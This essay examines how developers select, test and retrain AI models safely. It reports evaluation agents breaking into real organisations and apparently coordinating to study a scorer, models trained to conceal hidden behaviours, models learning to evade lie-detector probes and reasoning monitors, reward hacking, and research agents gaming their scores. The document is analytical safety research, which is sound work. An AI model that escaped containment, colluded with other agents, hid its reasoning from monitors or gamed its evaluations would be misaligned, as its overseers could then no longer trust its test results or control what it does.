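Suppose candidate A is worth 100 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, and costs 6 to check. Let z be the value of a guaranteed alternative at which the developer would be indifferent between checking a candidate and taking the alternative. For A, 6 = 0.3(100 − z), so z = 80. Candidate B is worth 60 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and costs 4.5 to check, so 4.5 = 0.9(60 − z) and z = 55. The developer should check A first because its z is higher. If A turns out to be worth 100, the developer saves the cost of checking B, and if not, B is still available. After the costs of checking, starting with A yields 58.65 on average and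 starting with B yields 57.30. If the developer could check only one candidate, B would be the better choice, yielding 49.5 on average against 24 for A.

The rule assumes that opening a box reveals exactly what is inside, but safety checks can miss harm. Suppose that A and B are harmful, rather than worthless, when they aren't good, and that the check misses one harmful candidate in ten. An A that passes will be harmful about 19% of the time, compared with 1% for B. When the reservation values account for this, B's is higher than A's whenever the harm is worse than about 59, which is less than the value of a good A. If the harm is worse than about 343, A isn't worth checking at all. The rule favours long shots because it ignores false passes, which are most common among long shots.

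The rule also assumes that a check has a fixed cost and can't cause harm. If checking A carried a 1% chance of a harm of 1,000, the expected cost would rise from 6 to 16 and A's reservation value would fall to about 47, so B would again be checked first. Finally, Weitzman assumed that the prizes are independent and that the searcher can't take a box without opening it. But candidates from the same training process may share a fault, so a bad result for A makes a bad result for B more likely, and a developer under pressure can release a candidate without checking it.

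### Tests that reached real organisations

The bandit model and Weitzman's rule both require safe exploration, but exploration was sometimes unsafe in 2026. From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

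METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A developer would have been wrong to count these agents as 1,200 independent trials, because hundreds of them took part in the same failure.

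Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported the next day that harmful code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. *Online Learning 2* had warned that its method would be invalid if an AI system could escape its training simulation. In these cases, the exploration phase had become a deployment phase even though no one had chosen a candidate.

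The incidents also interrupted the companies' work. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and, according to its September account *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. While evaluation is paused, a developer cannot look for rare failures in the models it has most reason to worry about. These episodes also affected OpenAI's later decisions about which models to release.

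The danger of a search depends on the number of trials and the danger of each. Suppose each trial has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing harm outside the test. Checking 20 candidates with 299 well-chosen inputs each takes 5,980 trials and carries about a 6% chance of harm. Testing them with random inputs for a one-in-a-million failure would take 60 million trials and almost certainly cause harm. But well-chosen inputs are meant to provoke failures, so each one is probably more dangerous than a random one. If each is ten times as dangerous, the chance of harm from the 5,980 trials rises to 45%.

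One response is to simulate everything the candidate model can act on. Williams and colleagues point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms they want to forecast. They had another AI model imitate the responses of real tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a third model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. Read-only access is still a connection to the outside, and its safety depends on whether the candidate can get past the barrier.

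Another response is to design learners that don't need to make the dangerous mistake in order to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable and essentially try everything. Their learner instead maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, and can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a cautious learner's total shortfall can grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof assumes that inputs come independently from a single distribution, an assumption that a determined attacker would violate.

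## Retraining until a model passes its misalignment tests

When a test exposes a dangerous model, the developer can keep the fallback or train and test another model. Heavy past spending and competition make retraining tempting. But a test that sometimes passes dangerous models will eventually pass one if the developer keeps submitting them. How strongly a pass indicates safety depends on why the earlier models failed and what the developer changed before trying again.

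This matters most for misalignment tests, which check for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model without such aims is *aligned*.

### Discarding failures or training them away

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on which measures of good behaviour developers should use in training, discusses an example by the researcher Matt MacDermott. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) In the example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only one in ten works. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to evade, because a small change to the numbers inside a misaligned model can make it pass without making it aligned.

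One strategy is to pick an idea at random, train a model, and test it only at the end. If it fails, the developer throws it away and picks another idea. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, and 9 of those pass too. So half of the models that pass are aligned:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

The other strategy is to build the test into training and penalise the model for failing it. Training reduces the penalty through many small changes, and the smallest change that lets a misaligned model pass the test leaves it misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, but only about 10% of those that pass are aligned, the same as without the test. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but this 10% is less certain because nobody can be sure how a penalty will change training.

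The test is the same whether a developer retrains the models that fail it or discards them. If the developer only discards them, no misaligned model can adapt to the test, so the test keeps its original accuracy.

Achieving that accuracy takes about 5.6 complete training runs on average (1/0.18), because only 18% of models pass. Training against the test would produce a passing model in about one run.

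A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would raise the chance that an accepted model is aligned from 50% to 90%. An aligned model passes both tests 81% of the time and a misaligned one 1% of the time, so 100 ideas yield an average of 8.1 aligned models that pass and 0.9 misaligned ones. The average number of attempts needed to get a passing model rises to 11.1.

Discarding models that fail achieves very little when fewer ideas work and the test is poorer. If one idea in a hundred works and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Better tests help, but the number of attempts needed grows quickly. With the same share of good ideas and two independent tests as good as MacDermott's, a model that passes both has a 45% chance of being aligned, but finding one takes an average of 56 attempts.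 Few companies could afford to train a frontier model that many times.

### When all the ideas fail together

These calculations assume that each idea succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, the ideas come from researchers who talk to one another, and developers try them on similar models with similar data. Many of the ideas will work if alignment is easy, and almost none will if it is hard enough.

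In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. The test still makes its errors independently each time. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%, as before. But if it fails, that is evidence against the whole list. A model fails 10% of the time if the ideas work and 90% of the time if they don't, so each failure divides the odds that they work by nine. A pass multiplies the odds by nine. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the odds that a model is aligned when the first pass comes on attempt n are

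(1/9) × 9 × (1/9)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/9)ⁿ⁻¹.

A model that passes on the first attempt therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for one that passes on the second attempt and 1.2% for one that passes on the third.

A developer who never gives up will eventually get a model that passes, whether or not the ideas work. A pass alone is therefore no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned returns to the original 10%. The calculation confirms this, because the chance of accepting an aligned model on attempt n is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹, which sums to 0.1 over all attempts.

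The table shows what the developer ends up releasing if it uses the fallback after a set number of failures.

| Attempts allowed | Ideas independent: aligned model released | Ideas independent: misaligned model released | Ideas all work or all fail: aligned model released | Ideas all work or all fail: misaligned model released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 16.4% | 9.9% | 17.1% |
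| 3 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 10.0% | 24.4% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% |

Even when the ideas are independent, retrying raises the chance of releasing a misaligned model from 9% to 50%, because the developer uses the fallback less and less often. The chance of releasing an aligned model rises just as fast. When the ideas either all work or all fail, a second attempt adds less than one percentage point to the chance of an aligned release and about eight points to the chance of a misaligned one. The developer should stop after one failure unless a misaligned model would do very little harm.

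Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose either 19% or 1% of the ideas work, with equal probability. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned, but one that passes on the sixth has about a 38% chance. A customer or regulator who learns that a model passed its tests should therefore ask how many earlier models failed them.

### Finding the cause before trying again

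Picking another idea at random ignores what the developer could learn from the failed model about its training. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan that uses this information. The developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to be helpful, harmless and honest. At several points, the developer audits the model with many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings and prompting it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant.

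If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer quickly looks for a likely cause. It might read the training logs, run the same test on earlier saved versions, or trace which training data contributed most to the behaviour. It then rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes the suspected cause, and trains again, repeating this until the audits find nothing. If the same problem keeps coming back, the developer should change its plans and try to explain why alignment looks so difficult. It continues monitoring the model after release, and looks for the cause again if there is a serious warning.

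The plan depends on this process being fairly likely to produce a model with no warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and on such a model being very likely to be aligned. Anthropic isn't certain of either hypothesis, and proposes the plan only for early systems that are about as capable as human experts. It expects systems that reason much better than people to be harder to align and better at evading audits.

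Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. When it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found *reward hacking* on coding tasks, meaning that the model got a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Anthropic adjusted the later training and partly reduced the problem. That is encouraging, but tests can expose this kind of cheating fairly easily, and a model that was hiding its aims would be harder to catch.

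Finding the cause is also the best way to deal with ideas that fail together. If the developer repairs a fault that all its models share, the next model has a better chance of being aligned than the last. But the repair has to remove the cause, for example by fixing a coding task so that cheating no longer earns a reward. Penalising the model each time the audit detects cheating may only teach it to cheat in ways the audit misses, as in MacDermott's example.

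### Selection pressure on the audits

Retraining a model until audits find nothing weakens them somewhat, even if the developer never trains on them. Anthropic warns that if a model passes only after many rounds, the developer may have accidentally selected it for its ability to evade the audits. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the methods it has in mind could plausibly go through thousands of rounds without weakening them much, but that with only two or three methods and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to cause a failure.

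Arithmetic shows why the estimates are so far apart. If each audit independently misses one misaligned model in ten, the chance that at least one of five misaligned models passes two audits is about 5%. With six audits, the chance that any of 1,000 misaligned models passes them all is about 0.1%. More audits would also reject more aligned models. If each audit wrongly failed one aligned model in ten, nearly half of the aligned models would fail at least one of the six.

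Six audits are much weaker if they all miss the same kind of misalignment. If one misaligned model in a hundred had that kind, the chance that at least one of 100 misaligned models passed all six audits would be about 63%.

Anthropic bases its optimism on having seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a developer is unlikely to know about misalignment that its tests missed. Anthropic also proposes a more direct check, in which researchers who know every audit would deliberately try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. Success would show that the audits were inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

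### How well audits find hidden behaviour

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with known faults so that researchers could measure how often an audit finds them. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours. These ranged from fairly mild ones, such as flattering every user, to more worrying ones, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem.

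The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to admit it. They taught the behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. Many of the models at first confessed readily when asked, so the researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions and trained the models to answer them uninformatively. In one version the models learned only from the uninformative answers, and in the other they also learned to avoid the original confessions.

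All the models kept their behaviours but confessed to them much less often. This closely resembles the expected result of training against a test in MacDermott's example, although here the researchers were trying to produce models that could hide their faults. A developer who penalised confessions in the hope of removing the underlying faults could get the same result by accident.

Sheshadri and colleagues audited the models with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. They counted an audit as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only ordinary chat and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write the openings of many different texts, which the target model then continued without its usual role as an assistant.

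Success rates varied widely with how the models were trained. Audits succeeded most often on models that had learned from documents and had practised only the uninformative answers, at 51.3% averaged over the tools. For models that had learned from demonstrations and had also learned to avoid confessions, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups a future misaligned model would resemble most. It might be harder to audit than any of them, because narrow training like theirs leaves unusually clear traces inside a model.

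Some tools made the agent perform worse. One altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases the agent had useful evidence but didn't recognise it. One tool's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was its hidden behaviour, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

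Progress since then has been modest. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tests an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. The add-on raised the agent's success rate on AuditBench to 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method in the same paper. That is only one percentage point above the best result in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, though the two experiments may not be exactly comparable.

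These success rates can't simply replace the 90% in MacDermott's example. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an audit would wrongly fail an aligned model. The agent also has to make ten guesses about every model it audits, so a developer who treated each guess as a finding would reject every model. Repeating the audit adds more guesses to check. On one model, the agent using ordinary chat found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. A developer who didn't already know about the bias would have had to pick the one correct guess out of 160.

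Still, a rough calculation suggests how far these audits fall short of what the retraining strategy needs. Suppose a developer could turn the best of them into a test that failed 58% of misaligned models and wrongly failed 10% of aligned ones. If one retraining idea in ten produces an aligned model, a model that passes has a 19% chance of being aligned. If the test caught only 22.2% of misaligned models, the chance would be 11%, barely above the 10% chance without a test. More capable agents may do better, and people with more time have sometimes done well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

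### Measures that may do more good in training

MacDermott's example assumes that training against the test does nothing to make models more aligned. In reality it might. Bayes' rule for odds separates the two effects:

odds of alignment after a pass = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds of alignment before the test.

In the example, the ratio in brackets is 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the odds after a pass are even. If training against the test makes the test useless, the ratio falls to 1, and the developer does as well as before only if the training raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 50%. If the ratio falls only to 3, raising the share to 25% is enough. The developer would also save several training runs. Whether to train against a test therefore depends on how much the training improves the models and how much it weakens the test.

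*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as ratings from people or other AI models. It argues that developers should train on some measures and reserve others for evaluation. The essay also presents the opposing view of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, that developers should never train on anything they use to inspect a model's thinking, because the model will learn to hide its thoughts when developers most need to see them.

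Experiments with lie detectors have tested this disagreement. The detector is usually a *probe*, a simple statistical model that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is deceptive. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. A simulated expert checked the answers that the probe flagged, and a cheaper simulated reviewer, who was easily fooled by plausible lies, judged the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a detected lie lost 1, and an undetected lie earned 2, so the most rewarding strategy was to lie without being detected.

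Whether models learned that strategy depended on three things, most importantly the share of lies the probe caught. Models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lied more than 85% of the time when the probe caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. When it caught 95%, one such model lied in 8% of its answers.

The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, models lied less than 25% of the time for realistic probes. Cundy and Gleave suggest that GRPO can lead a model to lies the probe misses because it trains the model on scores for its own answers, while DPO allows little exploration. The third factor was a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers.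 Staying close to the original model was safe because the models had already learned to be honest before the experiment, but it would be a poor choice for a model that was misaligned from the start.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with larger models. With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with one billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion, which is still high. Part of this improvement came from the larger models lying less before reinforcement learning began. But the part of the training system that scored the answers became better at learning the cheap reviewers' preference for undetected lies as the models grew.

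A probe can also raise false alarms when the answers differ from those it was trained on. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes trained on a different dataset and set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. In another test, they trained the probe on answers written by other models and applied it to the model's own answers. For an eight-billion-parameter model, settings that caught most lies flagged more than half of the truthful answers. They found that the developer could reject every flagged answer instead of paying an expert to check it and end up with about as much undetected deception. But they did not measure how their training affected the models' other abilities.

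### Training directly against a probe

In these experiments the probe only influenced the labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a riskier approach that uses the probe's score itself as the training signal. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, models quickly learned to evade it. In the experiments on harmful requests, the probe's penalty fell to zero while the models still gave many harmful answers, which is close to what MacDermott predicted.

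Behaviour did improve when the researchers updated the probe after every training step to keep up with changes inside the model. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B and MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, with little or no loss of general ability. The researchers then trained new probes from scratch on the finished models, which separated honest from dishonest answers almost as well as probes on the original model had.

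This is surprising, because the researcher Neel Nanda, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, had expected regular updates to be more dangerous. He thought a developer could probably still fit a new probe after training against a fixed one, but that repeated updates might leave nothing in the model for any probe to detect. The results suggest that this needn't happen, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that new probes worked well after training against older ones, although toxic language is much easier to spot than deception.

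*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* mainly checked its new probes on labelled examples of the same kind as those in training, which doesn't establish that the probes would catch the lies that the retrained model still tells. Lower harmfulness scores also didn't always mean better behaviour. The retrained models almost never refused a harmful request outright, and many of their answers were garbled. When asked how to make a bomb, one model described a "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. That answer is harmless, but it would not satisfy a developer who wanted the model to recognise and refuse dangerous requests.

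### Keeping some tests in reserve

A developer can train against one test and keep another, with different weaknesses, for the final decision. If the first test is a probe, a second probe may share too many of its weaknesses. A behavioural test, or an audit by people who were not involved in the training, might be better.

Two experiments discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* show how a model can exploit what a monitor misses. In one, OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning. The monitor had no access to the model's actions, so hiding its intentions was probably easier for the model than solving the tasks honestly.

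In the other experiment, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide deliberate security flaws in code. When the monitor was given only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When the monitor was also given the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the flaws were harmless. When Anthropic trained against both monitors together, the model did not find a way to use its reasoning to hide flaws better without alerting the monitor that checked the reasoning. Training against several different measures may therefore make evasion harder to learn, but it leaves fewer independent measures for checking the result.

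A held-out test gradually becomes less reliable as a developer retrains a model in response to its results, much as it would if someone kept adjusting a prompt and retesting it on the same data. This may hardly matter after a few rounds, but after hundreds the developer may need a new test. Automated retraining could run hundreds of rounds before anyone has time to build one.

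## Automated search for safer training methods

AI agents can now try hundreds of training methods in a couple of days. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) describes a study from August 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models looked for ways to retrain other models to misbehave less. Each method was tested through the model it produced. A useless method cost a few dollars, but one that improved every score while leaving a hidden fault could do far more damage if a developer used it on a deployed model.

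### How the search works

The agents dealt with one kind of failure at a time. First, four copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for research on the failure and compiled a shared guide to existing methods. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Each agent read the guide and the results so far, searched for newer work, and ranked a few ideas. It wrote a short paper on its top choice and a program that built the training data and trained the target model. If an AI monitor approved the code, the program ran for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. A separate evaluator scored the resulting model, and the agent shared the score with the other four and started again. Each team had up to 48 hours.

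The agents had to write the paper before they knew the result, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The rules also barred them from using benchmark data or copying a larger model's behaviour.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, or roughly $6 per attempt, not counting the graphics processors.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

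(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of three gaps scores 33%, although the ordinary average is 47%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by working on the easiest benchmark alone.

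### Ten failures

The target models were small, with two to seven billion parameters. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a model that had plenty of room to improve.

| Failure | Benchmarks used for selection | Held-out test | Attempts | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Choices between a reward and the user's real aim; tampering with a grading rubric | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 44 | 96% |
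| Deception (lying under pressure) | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Reference letters, biographies, racial stereotypes | Stories about two people | 170 | 60% |
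| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | The part of PrivaCI-Bench on European law | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims a source doesn't support) | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | Science questions from SciQ | 188 | 39% |
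| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 221 | 26% |

The percentages are for the best method in each search. They are a poor guide to which failures are easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks and target models differ from row to row.

The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a model could lose roughly 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the winner on reward hacking lowered its mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues accept that their check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't establish that ability is unchanged. Because the search ranked methods by safety alone, it could easily favour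 those whose losses were close to the permitted limit.

In a larger experiment, twelve agents sharing 96 graphics processors spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed the checks scored 21.6 out of 100 for safety. Another scored 48.0, but the checks rejected it because its model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 had this fault. A developer who measured only safety would have judged the higher-scoring method more than twice as good and chosen a much less helpful model.

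### Tests outside the search

Chen and colleagues held out one test for each failure, giving the agents no access to its data or scores. For all ten failures, the method with the best selection score also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. If the methods had made no difference, ten improvements out of ten would have been about as likely as ten heads in ten coin flips, or 1 in 1,024.

Selecting on several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, its winner closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and widened the gap on a third by 12%. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, training and scoring 453 models between them. The winners' average change was close to zero on tests the teams hadn't worked on.

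The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, with up to 14 billion parameters. For this test, Chen and colleagues picked the leading method with the best held-out score for each failure. Because they had used the held-out test to choose the methods, they needed another test.

The researchers tested the original and retrained models with Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models through conversation. An auditor model invents a situation meant to provoke the failure and talks to the target model for one, three or five turns. A judge model then rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The retrained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and length of conversation.

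The size of the improvement varied a great deal. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. If 1 counts as perfect, the methods closed 86% of the gap for prompt injection and 28% for deception. On the selection benchmarks, the same methods had closed 79% and 82%. The two scales measure different things, so the percentages needn't agree. But a developer with only the benchmark scores would have thought, quite wrongly, that the agents had dealt with deception about as well as prompt injection.

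The method with the best selection score also did not reliably do best in the audit. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit, slightly better than the winner, though the difference was within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. In a separate search on sycophancy, agents could try only ideas that an AI judge found surprising. Their winner beat the original winner on the selection benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely better than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods each for deception and prompt injection, so they can't say whether further search stops helping or just helps less. Still, a developer has some reason to stop early, because each additional attempt increases the selection pressure on the benchmarks and may add little to safety.

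### A trial on a production model

A company would eventually want to use such a search on the models it sells. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could change only the training data, a restriction meant to save time. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

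Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that comparison is biased in the agent's favour. Petri guided the search from the start, so the 65% is a selection score, not a held-out result. The audit also left out problems that matter in a released model, such as political bias. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could undo the benefit of such a small dataset.

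### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose training methods. These researchers wrote 30 proposals for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. Chen's team then trained models according to the proposals and scored them the same way as the agents' models. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best researcher closed 10%. On sycophancy, the agents closed 26% and the best researcher closed 12%.

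Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their proposals, while the agents had about 150 attempts at each failure and learned from every score. The agents' result is also the highest of many noisy scores, so it is exaggerated, just as the best of 20 inference settings looks better than it is. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better, given more time and stronger incentives.

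One of Anthropic's charts makes the difference between the agents and the researchers look larger than it was. On deception, it shows 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers, but the first number is an average of the best methods from several searches, while the second is an average of all six human proposals. The best human proposal closed more than half the gap.

The comparison does suggest that agents can be cheaper than researchers, again leaving out the cost of graphics processors. At $150 an hour, one proposal could cost $1,200 of a researcher's time, somewhat more than the whole 48-hour search by five agents. Starting from human ideas also didn't help the agents much, since 30 searches that began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 that didn't.

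The agents explored few distinct ideas despite many attempts. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that approach has a weakness that the tests miss, nearly all the candidates share it, and choosing the best of 221 gives little protection against it.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

A study from April 2026 is a warning about moving such results to production. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem meant to resemble people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model to recognise the better of two chatbot replies, using a much weaker model as its teacher. The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*:

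(trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score).

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000 in total. Both models were small, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

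One of the agents' ideas, applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, gave an improvement of half a point, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% in the original experiment, so the trial may not have tested the 97% method. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect vanished in production, which fairly describes this trial. The trial is weaker evidence about automated research in general, because the researchers tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's preferences and suspect that this was the problem.

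Giving each agent a different, vague starting point made the April search much faster, but giving five agents five different human proposals didn't help in the August study. The agents began with a wider range of ideas but had largely converged after about 20 attempts. A developer who wants candidates with different weaknesses may therefore have to enforce variety throughout the search.

### How A3 divides its data

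*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system for repairing safety failures that uses separate data to choose a method and to judge it. The system starts with one example of bad behaviour. An agent suggests types of request that might provoke the same behaviour, then generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests of each type. After ten rounds, the agent has 50 to 60 types.

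A3 puts 70% of this material into a training set, 20% into a validation set and 10% into an out-of-distribution test. The training and validation sets contain different requests of the same types, so a model could do well in validation just by learning those types. The out-of-distribution test contains only types that differ substantially from those in training. A second agent uses earlier results to choose which training settings and data mixtures to try next. It aims for a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% in general ability, while keeping the model from being too defensive about harmless requests.

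On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, A3 reduced sycophancy to 5.3% in its own out-of-distribution test. On a benchmark that other researchers built, sycophancy fell from 68% to 42%. The tests define sycophancy differently, but the gap suggests that the repair was narrower than A3's own test implied. One likely reason is that the same system generated both the training requests and the test requests, so any kind of request it failed to produce was missing from both.

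The method also depended on the model. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 46% to 12%. Because the Llama model lost its general abilities so easily, the agent used 85% of the training budget to preserve them. That left only 15% for the safety problem, and safety improved much less.

### When agents work on the score instead of the problem

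Agents in both of Anthropic's studies sometimes tried to raise their scores without doing what the researchers wanted. In the April study, some exploited patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring system, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it detected. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. The agents could also request scores on the test data as often as they liked, which effectively made the test part of the search. Limiting these requests stopped the gaming only at a very strict limit of around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

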